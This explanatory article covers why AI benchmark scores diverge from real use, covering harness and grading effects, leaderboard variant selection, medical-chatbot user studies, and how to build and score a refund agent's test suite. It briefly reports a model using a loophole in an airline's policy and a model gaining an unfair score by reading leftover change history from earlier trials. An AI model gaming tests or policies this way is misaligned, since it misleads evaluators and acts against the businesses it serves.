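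### How one model scored 42% and then 95%

The harness and the grader can change a score by much more than this. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, then 95% after corrections. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, explains the difference.

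Most of the increase came from the harness. The developers had run every model in their own harness, CORE-Agent, to make the comparison fair. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, it scored 78%, up from 42% in CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 dropped from 51% in CORE-Agent to 42% in Claude Code. Switching to Claude Code therefore turned Opus 4.1's nine-point lead into a 36-point deficit. The developers don't know why. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hold stronger models back.

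The rise from 78% to 95% came from correcting the grading. To allow for rounding and random variation, the developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When the three runs gave identical results, the range excluded answers that differed even slightly. According to Anthropic's guide, the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Other tasks could reasonably be read in more than one way, and one had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

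These faults mattered less when the best agents scored about 20%. As agents improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of their remaining failures, and the developers recommend checking the last unsolved tasks by hand. But checking only failures can raise a score and never lower it. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so that score, 95.5%, is not comparable with the scores below it.

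Faulty graders can also be too generous. According to the CORE-Bench post, τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents similar to the shop's refund agent, had counted empty responses as successes. In its successor, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic's guide describes this as a better solution for the customer, but the airline might well disagree, as might a shop whose agent found a similar way around the refund limit. Anthropic also describes tasks by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which agents were told to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it. Models that followed the instruction were therefore marked down.

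### Differences between computers

Agents on programming benchmarks install software and run programs, so their scores also depend on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six different allowances of memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than when the system strictly enforced the benchmark's recommended resources.

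Under strict limits, a momentary spike in memory use could kill the agent's working environment, and 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, more resources helped the agent solve more tasks. For a statistics task, for example, some models began by installing several large software packages, which used up all the memory under a tight limit, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less. The limit therefore favours one approach over the other, and a product team may have good reason to prefer either.

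The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless they know the models ran under the same conditions. This advice seems sensible, although a fixed threshold can't suit every benchmark.

Benchmark maintainers can fix some of these problems. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that its maintainers changed 28 tasks in May, after which no task remained unsolved. For version 4.0, they adopted Anthropic's method of setting resource limits, repaired further tasks and removed saturated ones, which reduced timeouts and errors. However, after such changes, scores from different versions of a benchmark are no longer comparable.

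### Picking the best of many variants

If a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, the score can be misleading even when every task is sound. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and that companies did not have to publish the results of such tests.

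The Arena turns votes into ratings. Leaving ties aside, model A's chance of beating model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

so a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes. A rating based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of roughly 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

Suppose a company submits 20 identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200, and each collects 3,000 votes. On average, the highest of 20 normally distributed results is 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best copy should score about 1212. The company can gain about 12 points by publishing that score, without improving the model.

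Real variants also differ in quality. For illustration, the last column below assumes a standard deviation of 25 points in their true ratings.

| Variants tested | Expected gain if all are identical | Expected gain if true ratings differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 40 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 48 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 58 points |

The 48-point gain from 20 variants is close to the gain of about 50 that Singh and colleagues found in their simulation. But under these assumptions, only about 3 of the 48 points are luck. The other 45 reflect a real difference, because Arena users prefer the chosen variant to the company's average one.

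Singh and colleagues also submitted two pairs of models to the live leaderboard. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and described their method in detail.

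LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the size of the simulated gain resulted from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than ordinary statistical error. It put the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this disappears as new votes come in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle.

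LMArena is right about the size of the bias from luck, and its figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table. It is also right about statistical error, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks its best result exploits that error. New votes will gradually correct for luck but won't remove the advantage of choosing from 20 variants when a competitor had only one. Whether that advantage is unfair depends on whether all developers knew they could do this. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew.

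LMArena promised to state the rule explicitly. If a developer tests more than ten variants at once, LMArena will also label the score "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues also pointed out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could buy, which may matter more to a team choosing a model.

### Publishing the audit

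In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would list what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the maintainers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard should also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise scores on their own private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test but disclosed nothing about how it had composed or vetted the test.

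The most useful addition would be a separate score that excludes the broken tasks, because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either SWE-bench audit and outsiders cannot calculate that score themselves. It should be read with care, though. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so removing the 82 faulty ones would raise o3's score partly because of that selection. The score would also depend on the reviewers, since the two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro would leave clean sets of different sizes, 531 and 482 tasks. Publishing the hidden requirements has a drawback too, because future models may train on them.

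An audit trail would help a team decide how far to trust a benchmark score, but not predict how its own product will perform. Even without its faulty tasks, SWE-bench Verified would still consist mostly of simple bug fixes in well-known open-source projects, a limitation that Brand and Denain describe in an analysis for Epoch AI. A company whose programmers work on a large private codebase would learn little from the benchmark about how much time a coding assistant would save them, or even whether they would accept the patches that pass its tests.

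## Studies comparing benchmark scores with results in real use

Even if a benchmark has no leaked questions and no grading errors, a model that completes 80% of its tasks can do much better or worse in a product, for four reasons. The product's tasks may differ, as when the shop adds its $100 limit on refunds. The users may also differ. In τ²-bench, a second model plays the customer, while real customers forget their order numbers and misread replies. The product may have a different harness or give the model different context, such as earlier conversations. Finally, the shop may define success differently. A benchmark counts a correct refund as a success even if the conversation annoys the customer so much that she never comes back.

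Researchers have studied these causes mostly one at a time, and mostly in medicine and programming.

### Members of the public using medical chatbots

The clearest evidence about users comes from a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

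Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
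|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models could name a relevant condition almost every time, but people who consulted them did worse at this than the control group, who did not use the models and had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups chose the right action about equally often.

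The transcripts suggest that information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they used the models' suggestions. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because people had left out symptoms. Of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

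The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The 60-point gap for naming conditions probably overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, so a model that produced a longer list had an advantage. For the choice of action, where participants and models each gave a single answer, the average gap was about 12 points, and the gap for Llama 3 could be due to chance. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more or less carefully than they did.

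Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded in the matching scenario.

The simulated patients are more relevant to the shop, because benchmarks for customer service often use simulated customers. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose the wrong one. If simulated patients did 10 points better in one scenario than in another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing an action, and no better at naming conditions. These estimates are rough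 because there were only ten scenarios, but they are still a reason not to use scores from simulated customers to predict how real customers will do.

### Newer systems and trained users

The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and Bean and colleagues posted a preprint in April 2025. Newer models would probably score higher on their own than the three tested, but it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

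The closest thing to a repeat is a much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of an agent. In the basic version, the user led the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either by asking the questions doctors learn to ask or by continuing for a minimum number of turns. The researchers counted a result as accurate if the agent's five suggested diagnoses included the one the user later reported getting from a clinician. By that measure, the other four versions were on average 28% more accurate than the basic one.

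All five versions ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from the instructions in the harness. This suggests that a product can recover some of what is lost when users leave out information. The study didn't test whether a product can also get users to act on good advice, because Breda and colleagues graded the agent's list, not the user's decision. They also had no group without AI, and fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis.

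People with medical training seem to benefit more from these models. In the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases of joint and immune disease. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also reports a gain in accuracy among 46 doctors who assess skin conditions in their work. On some of the questions, the model's answer or citations were wrong. The invitations to the study did not mention this, and the doctors sometimes relied on the model when they should not have.

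Training may explain the contrast with the public, since medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge the model's suggestions. But the cases also differed. Bean's scenarios involved common conditions that people could look up, whereas the students' rheumatology cases included one that none of them solved without a model, which left much more room for help. The same kind of model can evidently help one group of users a lot and another not at all, so a medical benchmark score means little without information about who will use the product.

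### The same cases in four formats

A benchmark can also cover the right subject in a format that users would never use. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their test required the model to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran 60 of the original cases through six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They kept the medical facts the same but varied the wording and the form of the answer.

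| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Average accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam instructions | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 76.7% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 85.0% |

The averages differed by less than 6 points, but the order of the models changed. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of six in the original format and fifth when it answered patients' messages in free text. Some of the change in ranking will be noise, because there were 60 cases and each was run twice.

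The answer format could determine the result on individual cases. In a separate test with an asthma case written by the researchers, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 trials with free text and in none of the 25 in which it had to choose a letter. But on the four clear emergencies from the original study, the models underestimated the urgency more often when they answered patient-style messages in free text (50% of answers) than in the original format (17%).

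Every one of the answers behind that 50% told the patient to see someone the same day. The model judges that converted the text into letters classified this as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now", so some of the change came from the grading. The experiment had no human users, so it can't show which format comes closest to real use. The effect differed in size and direction between models and between cases, so a simple correction, such as taking 5 points off every exam-style score, would not work.

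### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

SWE-bench counts a patch as a success when the tests pass. An open-source project's maintainers decide which submitted patches, called pull requests (PRs), to accept, or merge. They also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each one.

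To measure how often maintainers reject good work, METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would therefore score 100%.

On average, the models passed the tests on 56% of the 95 tasks, and the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 21%, a raw gap of 35 points. Correcting the merge rate by dividing it by 0.68 raises it to about 31%, which narrows the gap to about 25 points, or 24 in METR's more exact calculation. After this correction, the maintainers would still decline to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

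The control with human patches is the best part of this study, because without it the whole raw gap would seem to come from the models' faults. But with only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

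Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some were poorly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not properly fix the reported problem. A programmer can tidy up a poorly written patch in a few minutes, but may not notice that a patch breaks other code.

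The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems and doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The 24-point gap is probably too pessimistic for a coding assistant whose user reads every patch and asks for changes. It is a better guide for an agent that submits patches without supervision.

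METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. This could exaggerate the gap, because OpenAI's audits found that some SWE-bench tests reject correct patches. But when METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue.

### The same prompt in real accounts

Benchmarks usually put each question to a model that has no record of earlier conversations, but chatbot apps often give the model the user's history, saved facts about the user or standing preferences. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. The researchers also sent the same prompts directly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no history.

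Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and on all nine the answers from real accounts varied more than those given without history. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time without history but 35% in real accounts. For the clothing company Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. The models' behaviour differed greatly, but the quality of their answers may not have, since the best answer to such a question depends on who is asking.

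The other four prompts came from benchmarks, and most had a correct answer. On one question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the answers from real accounts included all four options. But Wang and colleagues had picked these four prompts because the models already answered them inconsistently, so the results don't show how much a whole benchmark score would change.

To estimate that, the researchers tested models on 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, each with an invented profile or a history taken from someone else's conversations. Scores for the same model varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on one leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without one. Irrelevant history can evidently make a model worse at exam questions, but how often this happens in real accounts is unknown.

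History may not explain all of the difference in recommendations either, because an app can add its own instructions to a prompt, which a direct request to the model lacks. ChatGPT users in the survey were told to switch memory on, so the effect may be smaller among people who keep it off. Half of those who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in. A team can avoid most of these problems by testing its own product with the context it will supply in use. The shop, for instance, should run its refund tests with past orders and old complaints in the prompt if the live agent will receive them.

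The harness can widen or close the gap in the same way. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, and models' scores improved significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A score published before the upgrade would have underestimated what the same model could do in a better harness, as the first score for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench did.

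### Why benchmarks still help with a shortlist

A team can't test its product on every available model, but benchmarks are quite good at narrowing the field when the differences between models are large. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together because a much stronger model is usually stronger at many things at once. A model that does badly on programming, mathematics and tool use is therefore unlikely to be the best one for handling refunds.

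The studies above give some support to using benchmarks to rule out weak candidates. METR says it is not arguing against using benchmarks to compare models. In its sample, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, and the share that maintainers would merge also rose. That share probably rose more slowly, but the evidence for this is weaker when METR looks only at models that were the best of their time. In Bean's experiment, Command R+ named a relevant condition least often on its own, and its users also named the fewest relevant conditions. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with using benchmarks in this way.

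Choosing between two strong models is much harder. Suppose the shop tests six models on its own refund tasks and compares the results with their scores on a public benchmark (the figures here are invented).

| Model | Public benchmark | Shop's refund tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 24% |
| B | 45% | 41% |
| C | 60% | 49% |
| D | 72% | 66% |
| E | 79% | 73% |
| F | 81% | 67% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. But the shop would choose the wrong model if it picked the one with the highest benchmark score, because F scores 2 points higher than E on the benchmark and 6 points lower on refunds. The correlation is high mostly because weak models like A score far below strong ones like F. Among D, E and F alone, it falls to 0.43.

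A rough calculation shows how much the size of a benchmark lead matters. It assumes that each model's result on the shop's tasks equals its benchmark score minus a constant, plus or minus its own strengths and weaknesses at refunds, which have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. If nothing else is known about the models, one with a 20-point lead on the benchmark is almost certain to be better at refunds. The chance is 96% with a 10-point lead, but only 64% with a 2-point lead.

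The true spread will differ from product to product, and a team can estimate it only by testing several models on its own tasks. METR's sample includes a real example of the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, so the benchmark could not separate them, but maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code. A company that cares about tidy code would have had good reason to prefer Claude Opus 4 despite its marginally lower score.

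It therefore makes sense to use a benchmark to discard models that are far behind and keep several of the leaders, including some a few points below the top. Price and speed may then matter more than the remaining difference in scores.

### How far the results apply

This kind of comparison can show that a cause is real because it changes one thing and holds most others fixed. But it can't give a team a number to subtract from a benchmark score. METR's 24-point figure comes from four maintainers and three Python projects, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a company's private code, let alone for refunds. A team also can't add up the gaps from different studies. For example, a product that asks its users good questions may lose little from missing information but still fail under a stricter standard of success.

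These studies also come out months after the models they test. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and the journal published the results in February 2026. By then, developers had replaced all three models with newer ones. METR's review was faster, but the newest model it covered was already about six months old at publication. A team choosing among newly released models will almost never find a study that tests them with users like its own, so it has to run the comparison itself.

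## Custom offline tests: how they are built and read

The shop needs an offline test suite to compare models on its own refund requests. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a great start, though teams often put off building a suite because they think it takes hundreds. Commey also advises starting with 20 but treats 100 as the practical minimum for a proper suite. A small suite can detect the large effects that early changes to an agent often have, but a mature product needs more tasks to detect smaller effects.

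### Building a suite for the refund agent

The shop can begin with the checks its staff already do by hand before a release, then go through complaints and bug reports, starting with the failures that hurt customers most. For example, the agent might have refunded one kettle twice, given a refund on day 40, or refused one on day 12 because it misread the delivery date. Each case becomes a task with a copy of the database from before the conversation, a description of the customer for a second model to play, and the correct final state of the database.

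On a good task, two people who know the policy would independently reach the same verdict. But staff can disagree even about the shop's 30-day rule. If a parcel arrived at 6 p.m. on 1 March and the customer writes at 8 p.m. on 31 March, one member of staff may count 30 days and another slightly more. The shop has to decide how to count the days, and put the answer in the agent's instructions, before it can fairly mark the agent wrong.

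Each task also needs a reference solution, a worked answer that passes every grader. For the broken kettle, this is the steps that lead to a single $40 refund. Running these steps through the graders shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct result. If a strong model still fails every time over many trials, Anthropic advises looking for a fault in the task before looking for one in the agent.

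The suite needs requests that the agent should refuse. If 36 of 40 tasks call for a refund, an agent that approves every request scores 90%. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app, so it tested questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. For the shop, the most useful cases fall just inside or outside a limit, such as requests on day 29 and day 31, or for $99 and $101.

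Every trial should start from a fresh copy of the database. Otherwise the refund from one trial will still be there in the next, and an agent that rightly refuses to pay twice will fail. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history from earlier trials. The shop should also use the same simulated date in every trial, because a kettle that arrived 12 days before the task was written will be past the 30-day limit three weeks later.

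The agent should run in the same harness that customers use, with the same instructions, tools and context, but with a test version of the payment system so that no money moves. Having a model play the customer makes these tests affordable, although Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better with a chatbot than real people did.

### Tests of new abilities and regression tests

The tests should include some tasks that the agent mostly fails. If the shop wants it to handle two refund requests in one message, a set of such tasks with a pass rate of 20% gives the developers something to work on. Regression tests check that the agent can still do what it did before, so their pass rate should be close to 100%. Once the agent handles double refunds reliably, those tasks can join the regression tests. The two groups need separate scores because, in a combined score, progress on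 double refunds could hide a new fault in ordinary ones. Anthropic describes a video-editing company, Descript, that runs the two groups as separate suites.

An agent that passes each of 40 regression tasks 99% of the time will pass all 40 in only 67% of runs (0.99⁴⁰). A team that blocked every release with a failure would therefore block about a third of harmless releases, so it makes sense to rerun a failed task several times before looking for a cause. A run with no failures is also limited evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence, 40 successes in 40 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

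Regression tests are especially useful when a team changes the model. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model had to be explicitly instructed to look up the customer's data before answering. GPT-4.1 had inferred the need for this step from the context. One extra instruction fixed the problem. Nubank runs its full test suite before any change of model.

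### Code, model and human graders

The refund suite needs several kinds of grader, because no single kind can check both the payment and the conversation.

| Grader | What it could check | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the refunds table contains exactly one refund of $40 | Fast, cheap and consistent | Can reject correct results its author did not foresee; cannot assess tone |
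| Model judge | Whether the agent explained a refusal clearly and in line with the policy | Copes with free text and with thousands of trials | Can vary between runs; needs checking against people |
| Person | Whether the agent treated an unusual case fairly | The best standard for subjective quality | Slow and expensive; people also disagree |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using a model judge where code won't work, and using people mainly to validate the results. It also recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find sensible approaches that nobody foresaw. The refund policy is a partial exception because it requires some steps. An agent that pays the right amount before the customer agrees has broken the policy, even though the refunds table looks correct. The grader should therefore check that the customer agreed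 before the payment, but it needn't require the lookups to happen in a fixed order.

Anthropic also favours partial credit. An agent that verifies the customer and identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and a score that reflects this helps developers see progress. But the customer gets no refund in either case, so the shop should also report the share of trials that pass every check.

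Model judges work better with narrow questions. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each aspect of quality, giving it written criteria, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

### Checking a model judge against people

A team can check how far to trust a judge by asking people to label a sample of trials and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge's sensitivity is the share of successful trials that it passes, and its specificity is the share of failed trials that it fails. The team needs both numbers because overall accuracy can mislead. If 78% of trials succeed, a judge that passes everything is 78% accurate and has perfect sensitivity, but its specificity is zero.

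Gupta and colleagues found that a judge can be less accurate than always guessing the more common label. Three analysts labelled each test conversation, and the majority label counted as correct. In a check of how the agent verified customers' input, always guessing the more common label would have been right 77.8% of the time, while a judge with a handwritten prompt was right only 68.9% of the time. Automatic tuning of the prompt raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%. However, this check had only about 27 test conversations, so the tuned judge got only about three more right than the constant guess. Another check, of delivery data, had about 245 test conversations, and tuning raised accuracy from 58.1% to 73.0%. This is better evidence that tuning helps, but even the tuned judge was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

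Tuning also made different models agree more often as judges. On one check, agreement between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version rose from 0 to 0.745, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Higher agreement makes the scores more stable, but judges can agree because they share a mistake, as Advani's five judges did.

The judge's errors affect the suite's score in a predictable way. If p is the true pass rate, then:

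judge's pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a true pass rate of 60%, the judge passes 0.90 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 56% of trials. The team can reverse the calculation to correct the score:

p = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most published results omit both this correction and a margin of error. The correction is also uncertain, because it relies on a limited number of human labels. If a judge passes 90 of 100 successful trials, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

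### When the judge treats two versions differently

A team usually wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one, and a judge with the same error rates on both versions is adequate for this. The judge above understates every difference by 15% but preserves its direction, so a rise in the true pass rate from 63% to 65% will appear as a gain of 1.7 points instead of 2.0.

A comparison of two versions can be misleading if the judge is less accurate on one of them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version.

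| Version | True pass rate | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 63% | 90% | 95% | 58.55% |
| New | 65% | 87% | 95% | 58.30% |

A true gain of 2.0 points now appears as a loss of 0.25. This could happen if the judge tends to mark down the new version's writing style. Schultzberg points to evidence that models favour their own writing, so a change of model is likely to cause this.

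Adding tasks does not solve the problem, because it reduces only random error. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the true pass rate rises from 60% to 61.6%, and the team tests each version on 1,000 tasks. The judge that is three points less sensitive to the new version reports a loss 58% of the time. By the same formulas, a judge that is equally accurate on both versions would report a loss about 27% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, the equally accurate judge would wrongly report a loss only 3% of the time, but the biased judge would do so 76% of the time.

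Bias can also make a new version look better than it is. Advani's judges tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of success. If a new prompt makes the refund agent sound more confident and this lowers the judge's specificity by 10 points, a version that still fails 35% of its tasks will score 3.5 points higher.

A team can correct for this by having people label trials from both versions and estimating the judge's error rates separately for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a team needs a good reason to apply one set of error rates to several models, and that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the result when two models have similar scores.

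This remedy requires many human labels if the differences are small. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 87% takes roughly 800 successful trials from each version. At a pass rate of 65%, people would have to label over 1,200 trials per version to get that many successes, and the judge would then save little work. With fewer labels, the team may be able to show only that the error rates differ by no more than three points. In Schultzberg's example, the true change could then be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. A model judge is therefore unreliable for detecting gains of one or two points, but it can still reveal large ones. Code that reads the refunds table avoids this problem for the part of the task it can check.

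### How often the agent succeeds

Because results vary between trials, a team should run each task several times. Two measures summarise the results. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its trials on a task, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each trial has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

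Pass@k suits a product that can make several attempts and keep one that works, such as a coding assistant that runs the project's tests. The refund agent can't do this because a wrong first attempt may already have moved money, so pass^k is more useful for the shop. If three customers write in about the same kind of broken kettle, there is only a 42% chance that the agent will handle all three correctly.

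The average pass rate of a suite is not enough to calculate pass^k. An agent that passes every task 75% of the time has a pass^3 of 42%. An agent that always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average, but its pass^3 is 75%. Developers would have to make the first agent more consistent and teach the second to do the tasks it fails. Calculating pass^k for each task and then taking the average distinguishes the two agents.

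### Error bars and paired comparisons

A suite contains a sample of the requests the agent could receive, so its score has a margin of error. With n tasks, one trial of each and a pass rate of p, the 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a pass rate of 70% on 200 tasks, the margin is ±6.4 points. On 30 tasks it is ±16.4 points.

Suppose a new version of the refund agent scores 76% on the same 200 tasks, a gain of 6 points. Because the tasks are the same, the team can compare the two versions task by task. If the team instead treated the runs as independent, the margin on the gain would be about ±8.7 points, and the improvement could easily be chance.

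| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 132 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 40 |

The new version fixed 20 tasks and broke 8. The other 172 had the same result both times, so they give no reason to prefer either version. With f tasks fixed and b broken, the gain and its margin are:

(f − b) / n ± 1.96 × √(f + b − (f − b)² / n) / n

This gives 6 points ± 5.1, so the true gain is probably between 1 and 11 points. Pairing requires only keeping the result for each task, and here it turns an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence of an improvement.

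The evidence that one version is better is the imbalance between fixed and broken tasks. When Liu and Han reran coding agents with nothing changed, the result changed on a median 13% of tasks, which would be 26 out of 200. The total of 28 changed results in the example is therefore unremarkable. But if the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur only about 4% of the time.

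A small suite can detect only large improvements. If a new version still passes every task the old one passed, it must also pass at least six that the old one failed for the improvement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Six tasks are a gain of 3 percentage points on a suite of 200, but 20 points on a suite of 30. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks therefore works only while the team expects improvements that large.

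Repeated trials reduce the uncertainty of comparisons much more than that of single scores. If Liu and Han's 13% applied to the shop, five trials per task would narrow the margin on a 70% score only from ±6.4 to ±5.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The margin on the difference between two versions could shrink from about ±5 points to about ±2 if the change affects all tasks about equally.

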